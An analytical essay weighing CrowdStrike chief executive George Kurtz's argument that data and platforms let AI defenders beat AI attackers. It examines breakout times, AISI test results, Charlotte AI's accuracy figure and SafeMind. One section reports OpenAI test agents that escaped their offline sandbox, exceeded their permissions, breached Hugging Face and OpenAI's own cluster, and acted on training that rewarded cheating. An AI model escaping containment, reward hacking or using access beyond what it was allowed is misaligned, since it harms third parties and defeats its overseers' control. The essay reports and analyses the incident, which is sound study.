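# George Kurtz on AI in Cyber Attack and Defense: Data, Platforms and "AI versus AI"

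## What Kurtz argues and where the argument comes from

George Kurtz is the co-founder, president and chief executive of CrowdStrike, an American company whose software detects and stops intrusions into organizations' computers. He was previously chief technology officer of McAfee, the antivirus maker, where he spent much of his time flying out to customers in trouble. According to *Standing up at the gates of hell* (Hackett, 2015), these visits persuaded Kurtz that more antivirus would not help these customers much, and that they needed software built around the techniques of spies. Dmitri Alperovitch, then McAfee's head of threat intelligence, agreed, and co-founded CrowdStrike with him in 2011.

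Kurtz argues that AI gives ordinary criminals the abilities of state hackers, and that defenders can respond with their own AI if it learns from a large store of security data and runs on a single platform. His company, CrowdStrike, sells such a platform, called Falcon. Subscriptions to Falcon and the company's other services were worth $6.26 billion a year by the autumn of 2026, according to *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026). Kurtz's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check each part of it.

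### How Falcon works

Falcon starts with a sensor, a small program that the customer installs on every endpoint, meaning every laptop, server or virtual machine. The sensor records which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. It sends these records, known as telemetry, to CrowdStrike's cloud, where all customers' records go into one store. A database called Threat Graph links them, so that an odd login on one machine and an odd command on another show up as parts of the same event. The prospectus for CrowdStrike's 2019 share offering put the volume at over one trillion events a week. CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report to American regulators, gives it as "trillions".

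This much data is needed to catch intruders that older antivirus products miss. Those products compare files with a list of known bad ones, but an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the operating system's own tools leaves no bad file to find. In the last quarter of fiscal 2019, 46% of the detections among CrowdStrike's customers involved no malware. To catch such an intruder, software has to judge a sequence of actions, each of which may look innocent by itself. It can only learn to do so from records of many ordinary and many hostile sequences. The industry calls products that work this way endpoint detection and response, or EDR.

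Suppose an intruder at a bank opens an administrator's tool, copies some stored passwords and connects to a second machine. The sensors on both machines report these steps, and algorithms in the cloud flag the sequence. An analyst confirms that it was an attack, so the case becomes a labeled training example. When the same sequence begins at a hospital the next day, the sensor there can stop it, although the hospital has never seen the attack. CrowdStrike promised this in its 2019 prospectus, saying that a discovery at one customer benefits all the others "automatically and in real time".

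The sensor sends heavy computation to the cloud but keeps enough detection logic on the machine to block or allow a program in real time, even when the machine is offline. CrowdStrike collects the data once and sells several uses of it. Falcon had 10 separately priced modules in 2019 and now has 33, including identity protection, vulnerability management and a SIEM, a system that gathers security records from many sources so that analysts can search and compare them.

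### The offense-defense balance

Kurtz's argument rests on a question about the offense-defense balance, which is whether a technology makes successful attack or successful defense cheaper and easier relative to the other. For example, if a shop starts selling a ten-dollar tool that opens most household locks in seconds, burglary becomes cheaper while protecting a home costs the same, so the balance moves toward offense. If locksmiths use the same tool to find out which locks fail, and then sell a cheap lock that resists it, the balance moves back toward defense, but only for households that buy the new lock.

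The word "relative" is important in the definition because a tool that helps attackers and defenders equally gives neither side an advantage, however powerful it is. *AI-based cyberattacks reshape cybersecurity* (Veiga, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, describing AI in roughly those terms in September 2026: "the benefit we get is also the benefit the attacker gets". Kurtz therefore needs some reason to think that AI will help defenders more than it helps attackers, and for most of the argument's history that reason has been data.

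### Four premises and a conclusion

CrowdStrike's *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC* (2025), a first-person post in Kurtz's voice, comes closest to a complete statement of his argument. It starts with the growing number of attackers and the slowness of existing defenses, then turns to AI agents, the data that trains them, and the platform that holds the data. The numbering and wording below are a reconstruction, but the quotations are Kurtz's.

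1. AI makes advanced attack skill cheap. "With gen AI, we're democratizing destruction," Kurtz said in August 2025 to Garfinkle (2025), in *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz on $290 million acquisition of startup Onum*.
2. Only AI can answer at the speed of such attacks. "The traditional SOC can't keep up," he said on September 16, 2025, in an interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *At CrowdStrike Fal.con, CEO George Kurtz says AI can help* (2025). A SOC is a security operations center, the team that watches for alerts and responds to them.
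3. Defensive AI is as good as the security data that trains it. "I've always believed that data is a key part of solving the security challenge," he told the video channel theCUBE (2025) in spring 2025.
4. One platform is the best place to gather that data and act on it. "What's best for our customers is a single platform," he said in the same interview of September 16, 2025.

Kurtz concludes that defenders who have both the data and the platform can win. On September 1, 2026, he told an audience that CrowdStrike was "giving the power back to the defender" (CRN, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, 2026).

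Three of these quotations come from interviews with theCUBE, a paid media partner of the events where Kurtz spoke. They are good evidence of what he thinks, but the interviewers were not testing his views.

The first premise is Kurtz's own. He has long pictured attackers as a pyramid, with a few highly skilled state groups at the top, organized criminals in the middle and a mass of politically motivated amateurs at the bottom. Techniques have always spread from the upper tiers to the lower ones. He told theCUBE that a technique is like a nuclear weapon, which is very hard to invent but much easier to copy if somebody leaves one lying around. He conceded that the lines between the tiers "were blurring even before the big push around AI", so AI is speeding up a process that had already begun. It makes existing attackers more capable and enables attacks by people who could not have carried them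 out before. The 2025 post gives the example of malware that queries AI models once it is on a machine and then writes attack scripts tailored to that machine.

The second premise adds the word "only" to what Kurtz says. His claim is that teams of humans are too slow and that AI agents are the remedy, which is weaker and more plausible. His case rests on breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. In spring 2025 he gave the fastest recorded case as 51 seconds. A person working through a queue of alerts will not respond that quickly, which shows a need for automation but not necessarily for AI. A fixed rule that cuts a suspicious machine off from the network also acts within a second. Some defenses don't depend on response speed. For example, an account that can reach only two machines limits a thief however fast the thief moves.

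"As good as" in the third premise is also slightly stronger than "a key part". In 2019 the company said that AI algorithms depend on the quality and volume of their training data, and on picking the right features from it. Kurtz puts most weight on labels. To train its AI assistant, Charlotte AI, CrowdStrike used ten years of recorded judgments by its own analysts, who monitor customers' systems through a service called Falcon Complete. Kurtz told theCUBE this was luck ("Sometimes it's better to be lucky than good"), because the records had accumulated before anyone was thinking about generative AI.

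He often adds that the data forms a "moat", meaning that rivals cannot copy it. This is separate from the claim that more data makes a defender's AI better, because it concerns competition with other security companies rather than the contest with attackers. The four-premise argument does not depend on it.

The fourth premise is the least settled. In spring 2025 Kurtz told theCUBE that "there isn't one platform to rule the world", and that this applied to CrowdStrike as well as its competitors. Falcon has no firewall, for instance, and takes in data from companies that make firewalls. By September he was recommending "a single platform". The two statements are consistent if a platform is a place to combine records from any vendor's products, which is all the reconstructed argument requires. They are harder to reconcile if he means platform consolidation, which is replacing many vendors' products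 with one vendor's linked ones. CrowdStrike promotes consolidation in its annual report, where it calls Falcon "the definitive platform for cybersecurity consolidation".

The four premises describe what defenders need, but they don't establish that having it is enough to win. Attackers also use AI, often the same models, so the argument needs a fifth premise, that defenders gain more from data and a common platform than attackers gain from AI. Kurtz tends to assert this more than argue for it, and he is more modest when asked directly. He told theCUBE that he did not know whether there would ever be absolute security, and that each year at the RSA industry conference he finds that things are "still getting worse". "Win" should therefore probably mean keeping an advantage, or at least not losing ground, rather than ending breaches.

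### Whose phrases these are

Other people coined several of the slogans associated with Kurtz. "AI versus AI" is close to the title of a company blog post, CrowdStrike's *AI vs. AI*. Kurtz's own closest phrase is "the battle of AI", which he predicted in a March 2024 CNBC interview, reported in NBC Los Angeles' *CrowdStrike CEO says cybercriminals are leveling up*. "Fight AI with AI" is a reporter's summary in DHInsights' *CrowdStrike turns to AI as hackers get smarter* (2025), where Kurtz speaks of "an arms race for AI superiority". Hackett applied "fighting fire with fire" to the company in 2015, and the company later used the phrase in a headline on its own site, CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* (2025).

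"Defenders can win" is also a paraphrase. The closest wordings are the line about giving power back to the defender and the September 2025 post's vision of a future in which "adversaries are defeated".

### From "community immunity" to AI agents

In 2015 Kurtz made much the same argument about the cloud. He told Hackett that online fraudsters had once worked a street corner and could now, because of the cloud, work the entire globe. His answer was to use the cloud as well: "We need to work at the same speed they're working." CrowdStrike learned what attacks looked like from data its customers sent in, and called the result "community immunity". The company also promoted fast installation, and Hackett reports that Kurtz's team had one financial firm with 77,000 devices running in two hours. Kurtz also said that Hurricane Panda, a Chinese hacking group, fled a machine it had infected after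 finding traces of CrowdStrike on it.

Hackett's profile does not mention AI. Kurtz now says that CrowdStrike was an AI company from the start, though "it was just machine learning at the time", and the company wrote in its 2019 prospectus that its founders had believed from the outset that AI would drive the future of security. A short magazine profile is weak evidence against that. Still, the public emphasis changed between 2015 and 2019, from sharing data to training algorithms on it. The third premise appears in full in the prospectus, along with the "network effect" by which each new customer's data improves protection for the rest. CrowdStrike also wrote there that it had "turned the tables" on attackers, who had an asymmetric advantage over existing products. In its 2026 annual report, the company says attackers have the same advantage over older products, and that this advantage has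 intensified as they turn to automation and AI.

The first premise took its present form with generative AI. In the March 2024 interview, Kurtz described more adversaries "with lower skill levels, but operating at a much higher skill level". In theCUBE's spring 2025 interview, he discussed an "AI paradox", in which companies that hurry to adopt AI give intruders more to attack. This is a different problem from the one in the four premises. TheCUBE's summary credits the phrase to Kurtz, but in the transcript the interviewer, Dave Vellante, introduces it with "I call it". Kurtz readily took up the idea and compared an AI agent inside a company to "a super user on steroids that has no guardrails". Since then he has sold both AI that does security work and security for other people's AI.

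CrowdStrike presented its idea of an "agentic" security team in September 2025 at Fal.Con, its annual conference. The company announced seven AI agents for jobs such as analyzing malware and hunting for intruders, and a tool that lets customers build their own. Kurtz described one analyst directing a fleet of agents instead of working on one threat, and he borrowed the car industry's five levels of self-driving to measure progress. The company estimated that most security teams were at level one or two. The goal was "security AGI", a system that keeps improving itself until it outperforms people at security work, though he told the audience that this would not come "anytime soon", according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2025* (2025). In the post that followed, humans remained in command because machines bear no accountability.

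Kurtz's diagnosis shifted in 2026. *Quote of the day by CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) features a line that restates the two-sided view, "The agent of today is both a friend and a foe", but the larger change came at Fal.Con that September. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the lesson Kurtz drew was that "the attackers had frontier AI, and the defenders didn't". CrowdStrike responded with SafeMind, a family of security models developed with the chipmaker Nvidia, which repeatedly attack and then protect a digital replica of a customer's systems. Defenders now needed models as capable as the attackers', in addition to the data that had set them apart a year earlier. This makes the third premise harder to satisfy than it was in 2025, because a defender with excellent data and a second-rate model could still lose.

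## AI versus AI: whether attackers or defenders gain more

Kurtz put his first two premises more strongly than before in his September 2026 keynote. He said his pyramid of attackers had existed only because offensive skill was scarce, and it took a state to pay for the talent, tools and patience. "But the scarcity is over," he said in CRN's transcript, and every attacker now has "nation-state capabilities". He also stopped using breakout time, the number he had presented at the conference for years. He said attacks now run at "inference speed", the speed at which an AI model produces its output, leaving defenders "no time at all".

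### What the breakout figures show

In the transcript, average breakout time falls from 62 to 48 to 29 minutes. The fastest case of the past year took 27 seconds, not the 27 minutes given in the transcript, where CRN's editors added the wrong unit in brackets. CrowdStrike (2026), announcing its *2026 Global Threat Report*, gave an average of 29 minutes for 2025 and a record of 27 seconds. Veiga also reports 27 seconds, citing the company's president. The average covers only criminal groups. It fell 40% from 2024, which the company describes as a 65% increase in speed.

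CrowdStrike attributes the fall in breakout times to AI. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, makes the best objection. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that breakout times in CrowdStrike's own graph have fallen steadily since 2021, while ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. AI could still explain the fall in later years, but Hutchins finds little evidence of that in the company's report. He thinks most intruders follow a few familiar routes that an ordinary script could automate, and that they haven't bothered because their attacks already succeed.

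"No time at all" is also not literally true. Hutchins estimates that a leading model would need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes just to read his essay. Worms were already faster than that in 2003, when the number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. AI could speed up the part of an intrusion that people still do by hand, which is exploring a network after the first break-in and gaining more privileges.

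His other objection matters more for the second premise. If the average is 29 minutes, an organization has less than that to get from the first alert to containment. In many companies the security team has to consult other departments before locking an account or disconnecting a server, and Hutchins says this can take days. If containment takes 30 minutes, an average human intruder is faster than the defenders, even if their AI system assesses alerts in a millisecond. AI that only sorts alerts therefore doesn't solve the problem Kurtz describes. The organization also has to let software act without asking, whether that software is an AI agent or a fixed rule.

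### How scarce attack skill is now

CrowdStrike's headline figure for AI use is an 89% rise in activity by "AI-enabled adversaries". The announcement doesn't define how much AI use makes a group "AI-enabled", or give the share of the extra activity that involved AI. Of its three named examples, one is a Russian state group and another is North Korean. The examples show existing attackers becoming more efficient, not amateurs matching the abilities of states.

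Kurtz's latest claims are vaguer. On CNBC on December 2, 2026, as Thoelcke reports, he said almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. A loose definition of "AI-assisted" would include both a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct a phishing email and a fleet of agents that carries out a whole intrusion. He also said discovered vulnerabilities had risen to 17,000 from 4,000 a year earlier, but didn't explain who counted them or over what period. A discovered vulnerability isn't an attack, and if defenders found most of the 17,000, the rise is partly good news. He also described Artx, a toolkit from China whose user types a target's name and leaves the rest to agents. He said 12,000 versions are in use, but didn't say how often they succeed.

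The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has better-defined numbers. In its test "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. This would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, and AISI reports that it also took over a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, where no model had succeeded before. Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June 2026.

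Hutchins uses the first of these results to argue that AI attacks are still expensive. He estimates that an attempt costs $2,500 to $12,500, which makes each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people. But AISI had published the better result months before he wrote. At 6 successes in 10 attempts, the same cost per attempt gives about $4,000 to $21,000 per success. The trend also weakens his argument. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models with ten professionals to measure how long human experts need for the hacking tasks that models can complete half the time. The length of those tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

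AISI's networks are small, though, and nobody defends them. A model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The results show that models can carry out the steps of an intrusion, but they are weak evidence that models could do so on networks with working security software.

Kurtz's claim about "every attacker" also depends on who can get the models. Criminals can download open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and run them without a provider's safeguards. In 2025 these models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months on AISI's internal tests. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jump in capability. Some attackers use commercial models despite their safeguards. AI Era's *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki summary of a security company's findings,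 describes one person who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks. Kurtz is right that skill is becoming easier to get, but many attackers still use models some months behind the best.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Kurtz's main example is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark where agents must turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the safety filters it uses in public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got around both restrictions.

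Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unsolvable tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

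The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained them legitimately. Hugging Face inferred that the agents broke in to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents gained nothing by breaking in.

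Kurtz said Hugging Face "was spared because of the agent's intent, not the defense". The evidence mostly supports him. The agents stole credentials and gained administrator access to several internal clusters, yet the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test, according to the Hugging Face report quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). A Hugging Face employee said in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents ran every destructive command to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. "Not the defense" is a little unfair, since OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents with detecting and stopping the intrusion. But by then the attacking agents had had time to do serious damage.

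Although their aim was narrow, the agents also attacked OpenAI's own network from July 13 to 19 and took administrator control of a research cluster.

Kurtz also said that Hugging Face's security tools detected the activity but didn't raise enough alarms to page anyone. This is correct but awkward for his argument. Hugging Face was already using language models to sort its security records, and TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that this system connected the signals but failed to alert the staff on call. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the rival vendor Kaspersky, adds that Hugging Face's defenses blocked numerous attempts over several days and nobody followed them up. Part of Hugging Face's remedy was to make sure that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which doesn't require a frontier model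 (one of the most capable general-purpose models available).

His case is stronger on forensics. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyze the intruders' commands, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and did in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, who has no security product to sell, wrote on his blog that the episode makes the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms defenders (Willison, 2026). The refusals hampered the investigation, but they don't explain how the agents got in. Hugging Face advises having a capable model ready on one's own hardware, which a company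 can do without buying a security vendor's model.

The incident is also a poor example of "inference speed". According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on July 11 and spread across its clusters on July 12, which seems slower than the 29-minute average for human criminals. Criminals also didn't have the model responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and most of the rest to an internal prototype.

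OpenAI drew a different lesson than Kurtz did, blaming training that had rewarded cheating, as well as its own weak containment and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company on June 27. CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the investigation from its early days, so Kurtz knew the case better than most of the people he accused of misreading it. Both lessons can be right, since his concerns what victims need and OpenAI's concerns how to stop its agents from attacking anyone.

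### Whether defenders lacked frontier AI

Kurtz's claim that defenders lacked frontier AI is true of Hugging Face in July 2026 but wrong about defenders in general. CrowdStrike, for example, had access to it.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. It announced the model together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations, including CrowdStrike, access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the initiative's cost at more than $100 million. Partners also received the stronger version that succeeded in 6 of AISI's 10 attempts. OpenAI's similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives vetted security teams models that refuse fewer requests.

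Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the opposite of Kurtz at Kurtz's own conference. *CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Right now, we are in what I call the defender's window." He meant that defenders have access to advanced AI before attackers catch up, but limited time to use it. Brockman also has an interest in his view, since his company sells that access.

These programs help only their members. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the break-in. PromptArmor notes that reduced-guardrail access often covers only some of a provider's models. It is also unclear whether such access would have solved Hugging Face's problem. A more accurate version of Kurtz's complaint is that the best-connected defenders had frontier AI early and most others didn't.

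### How SafeMind is supposed to work

SafeMind, the product Kurtz announced as the remedy, has two models. Red Tempest attacks and Blue Solano defends. CrowdStrike built both by further training Nvidia's open Nemotron models on its own security data. A layer of software known as a harness gives the models their tools, memory and permissions, and it can also run other companies' models. The system works in a loop:

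1. CrowdStrike sets up a replica of the customer's systems, so that an attack can't harm the real ones.
2. Red Tempest looks for a path through the replica, for example from an employee's laptop to the payroll database.
3. Blue Solano tries to close the path, perhaps by removing a permission or adding a detection rule.
4. The harness sets the models against each other again, to check the protection and to improve both models.

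The harness can then act on the risks it has found, so SafeMind does much of its work before an intruder arrives, when speed matters less. This approach is closer to Hutchins's advice to harden the network first than to the claim that defenders must react at inference speed, although Hutchins says hardening does not require AI.

A replica can only reveal the weaknesses it reproduces. If the company has forgotten about an old server, the replica will probably lack it too, but an intruder may still find the server. The industry analyst Fernando Montenegro nevertheless considers the specialized models a defensible bet and the replica promising (Montenegro (2026), in *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*).

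CrowdStrike's launch announcement (2026) reports a 29% higher detection rate, remediation six times as fast, and 99% lower cost, all compared with "leading frontier models and open-source baselines". The company doesn't name the models or the tasks. It also gives no starting values, so a 29% higher detection rate could mean 90% instead of 70%, or 13% instead of 10%. The figures are marketing claims for now, because they come without a test by an outside group, and they don't show whether customers with SafeMind suffer fewer breaches.

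### Which side gains more

Attackers have an advantage because they need only one working path, while defenders have to close all of them. AI lets attackers try many paths with little effort. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered failed, but the agents still got in. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is over 99%. Defenders can't tolerate nearly as many errors, because staff would soon switch off a system that wrongly blocked one legitimate action in a hundred. Human approval also slows defenders, as CyberScoop argues, while attackers with more money can buy more computing power.

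But failed attempts leave traces. According to the training organization SANS, the OpenAI agents were loud and repetitive because nobody had told them to be quiet, and companies should rehearse for a quieter version. A stealthy attacker would have to make fewer attempts.

Slow patching gives attackers a longer-lasting advantage. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write a patch, and every customer has to test and install it. Attackers can use the flaw in the meantime, and they can also learn where to look from the patch announcement. The software company Box, writing as a customer in *Moving at machine speed*, says that a patch can be two days away and that there are too many new flaws to analyze each one deeply on the day it appears. Box therefore first checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw, and shields it until the patch arrives. Even instant patching would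 leave a gap, because attackers exploit some flaws before they are publicly disclosed. CrowdStrike's threat report puts that share at 42%, presumably of the vulnerabilities CrowdStrike saw attackers exploit.

Defenders' main advantage is that they can search their own systems first. They have the source code and the passwords, and they don't need to hide. A fix also lasts, since it removes the flaw for every attacker. In a two-week sprint, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several real ones, including a fault that let an attacker impersonate other users. This is good evidence that the method works on a real system, but AISI used a small, expert team and did not measure how much harder the platform became to attack. Defenders' private knowledge may also help them less than it used to, since OpenAI's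 models found new routes into Hugging Face without its source code.

AISI, the British government's AI testing body, takes a middle position. According to the summary of an AISI evaluation in LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, defenders keep a structural advantage because they can "shape the battlefield", but only if they have basic security in place and use AI themselves. Neither AISI's simulated networks nor Lyptus's tasks pit an AI attacker against an AI defender, so no measurement here directly shows which side gains more.

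Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the defender. A company that runs its own cloud service can use AI to find a flaw and fix it on every machine the same day. A hospital with old equipment may wait months for a patch, or never get one, while attackers use the same models to find the flaw. AI seems likely to favor organizations that control their software and can change it quickly, and to favor attackers against most others. Kurtz's customers include both kinds of organization, and a better model alone will not move a customer from one group to the other.

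## Data as the defender's advantage

Kurtz has expected AI to favor defenders mainly because of their data. He made this argument most forcefully in March 2026, when investors worried that AI would make many software companies obsolete. He called Falcon "a vertically integrated net data creator and third-party data aggregator", according to Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike* (2026). A net data creator, in this sense, is a company whose product generates new records, such as a sensor's record that a program has started. An aggregator collects records from other companies' products.

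Kurtz calls this data a moat, a word that combines three claims: that the data exists nowhere else, that it makes CrowdStrike's AI measurably better, and that rivals can't catch up. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, if five vendors each had data that made their AI excellent, their customers would be very well protected, but none of the vendors would have a moat.

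CrowdStrike wrote in December 2025 that it is the only security company with over a decade of decisions made by Falcon Complete, its managed service. This is true by definition, since Falcon Complete is CrowdStrike's own team, and every security company likewise has records that exist nowhere else.

### How the feedback loop works

Kurtz told theCUBE in September 2025 that CrowdStrike has "the Reddit of security data", a reference to the discussion site whose posts have often been used to train language models. He listed four sources: telemetry from sensors, the labels that Falcon Complete's analysts attach to it, the work of a threat intelligence group, and what the company's incident responders learn from helping clients after break-ins.

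The labels are probably the most valuable part. A raw record may show that somebody opened an administrator's tool at three in the morning, but not whether this was an intruder or an engineer repairing a server. An analyst who investigates can answer that, and can record which details settled it. CrowdStrike describes the loop in a December 2025 post and another on its human-AI feedback loop. With the commercial step from its 2019 prospectus added, it goes like this:

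1. Sensors record trillions of events a day, and Falcon raises an alert when a sequence looks suspicious.
2. Analysts decide whether the alert is a real attack and note their reasons. Threat hunters and incident responders add cases of their own.
3. CrowdStrike trains its models on these decisions and compares the models' verdicts with the analysts'.
4. The improved AI deals with simple alerts, which leaves analysts more time for hard ones. They also correct the AI's mistakes, and both activities produce new labels.
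5. Better detection attracts customers, who install more sensors.

The step from better detection to more customers is the least certain, because companies also choose security products on price and convenience. Also, if an attack never raises an alert, analysts have nothing to label, and the next model won't learn from it. CrowdStrike's threat hunters look for such attacks, but they can't know how many they miss.

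In September 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) described a second loop, local to each customer. The company's agents store the corrections and decisions made in one organization and use them only there. Keeping them local makes sense because a login at three in the morning is normal at a hospital but odd at a primary school. But it also weakens CrowdStrike's competitive advantage, because a rival's AI could learn the same things after working for the same customer for a while.

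### What the 98% figure measures

The main published evidence that the data improves AI concerns Charlotte AI, CrowdStrike's assistant, which sorts alerts into real attacks and false alarms. In April 2025, the company's chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, said it reaches the same conclusion as human analysts 98% of the time (Kell, 2025, *CrowdStrike’s CTO says humans are still critical in battling cyberattacks*). It takes seconds, while a person takes about five minutes.

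In a footnote to its launch announcement that February, CrowdStrike (2025) had defined "accuracy" as the rate at which Charlotte AI's decisions match those of the Falcon Complete team. The company didn't publish the number of alerts in the test, or how many of the errors were missed attacks rather than false alarms. It claimed that the tool saves an average of more than 40 hours of work a week, assuming five minutes per alert. That implies at least 480 alerts a week for an average customer, with Charlotte AI and the team disagreeing on up to about ten of them.

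Charlotte AI can agree with experts and still be wrong. Falcon Complete supplied the labels used both to train and to test it, so if Falcon Complete's analysts tend to miss some kind of attack, Charlotte AI can miss it too and still get a perfect score. These analysts also review Charlotte AI's output in their daily work. If they saw its verdict before giving their own, that alone would make the two agree more often.

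A bigger problem is that real attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of a company's 10,000 alerts are real attacks, and that its AI correctly classifies 98% of both real attacks and false alarms. It catches 49 of the 50 attacks, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,950 false alarms, or 199. Analysts have to read 248 flagged alerts, of which about one in five is real. This is far better than reading 10,000, but the AI has also dismissed one real attack, which perhaps nobody will look at again.

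Stefan Axelsson described this problem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), arguing that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The problem also makes overall accuracy a poor measure. In the example, a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.5% accurate but would catch no attacks. CrowdStrike could settle much of this by publishing the share of real attacks that Charlotte AI dismisses.

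Security teams have always had to choose between sensitive detection, which produces many false alarms, and strict detection, which misses subtle attacks. CrowdStrike argued in a December 2025 post that this constraint "disappears" once AI can reliably sort any number of alerts. Suppose the company in the example makes its detection more sensitive and gets 100,000 alerts, 60 of them real. At the same 98% accuracy, the AI catches 59 attacks and raises about 2,000 false alarms, so only 3% of the flagged alerts are real. The company catches ten more attacks than before but has ten times as many false alarms to read. The constraint therefore remains at 98% accuracy, though it could disappear at a much higher accuracy.

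The figure has hardly changed since. In December 2025 CrowdStrike still gave it as "over 98%" for endpoint, identity and cloud alerts, and its product page had the same number in September 2026, measured against the same team. Accuracy could have risen from 98.1% to 99.8% and still be reported as "over 98%". CrowdStrike (2026) reported in March that early internal tests with Nvidia's models had more than tripled triage accuracy in "high-confidence benign classification". An accuracy of 98% can't triple, so this must measure something else, perhaps how many harmless alerts the AI can dismiss with confidence.

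### Whether the data is what makes the difference

None of these figures isolates the effect of the data. To measure that effect, CrowdStrike would have to train one copy of a model with its data and another without it, then test both on attacks that neither had seen. Training several copies on different amounts of data would be even better, because it would show how much the fifteen-year archive adds to a small set of good examples.

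The SafeMind models come closest. *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* (Riley, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike trained them on telemetry, threat intelligence, analysts' annotations and fifteen years of incident response work. NVIDIA reports that Blue Solano, the defensive model, was more accurate than leading frontier models in CrowdStrike's internal evaluations. If that result holds up, specialized data can make up for much general ability. But these tests are as hard to check as the company's launch figures, and the model may have improved mostly because it was trained on the particular task, which a rival's data could make possible just as well.

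CrowdStrike cites the 2025 evaluation by MITRE, an American nonprofit that tests security products by imitating known attackers' methods. The company reports that Falcon detected and blocked 100% of the attacks with no false positives. This is a good result for Falcon as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the data contributed. It also doesn't show whether CrowdStrike's data is better than that of Microsoft, SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks, because they didn't take part that year.

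### AI labs and rival vendors

On CrowdStrike's August 2026 earnings call, Matt Hedberg, an analyst at the bank RBC, asked why the company would keep its position if the AI labs began to release security products. Kurtz answered that CrowdStrike had fifteen years of labeled data on attacks and how to stop them, which was "not available outside of the CrowdStrike walls". He repeated that "we are net data creators", and said the company constantly uses new data from endpoints to update its algorithms. He also gave a reason that has little to do with data, which is that customers want a security company they can trust.

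General models such as Mythos find serious flaws in software without any telemetry from customers. Kurtz answered this objection in a CNBC interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *George Kurtz on cybersecurity strategy*, by saying that finding vulnerabilities in source code is "one facet" of security. If developers removed every vulnerability in the world, he said, "you would still have break-ins", because thieves would log in with stolen passwords. He is right, since source code can't show that the person using an employee's password is somebody else.

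His other reply, from March 2026, is that customers want prevention in real time, so a product must get its data "in milliseconds" and make a decision. This is a good argument for having a sensor on the machine, but a weaker one for having fifteen years of data. A large model is too slow to approve every program that starts, but a lab could train a small one to do it. The lab would then have to build a sensor and persuade thousands of companies to install it, which is a serious obstacle even with all the data it wanted.

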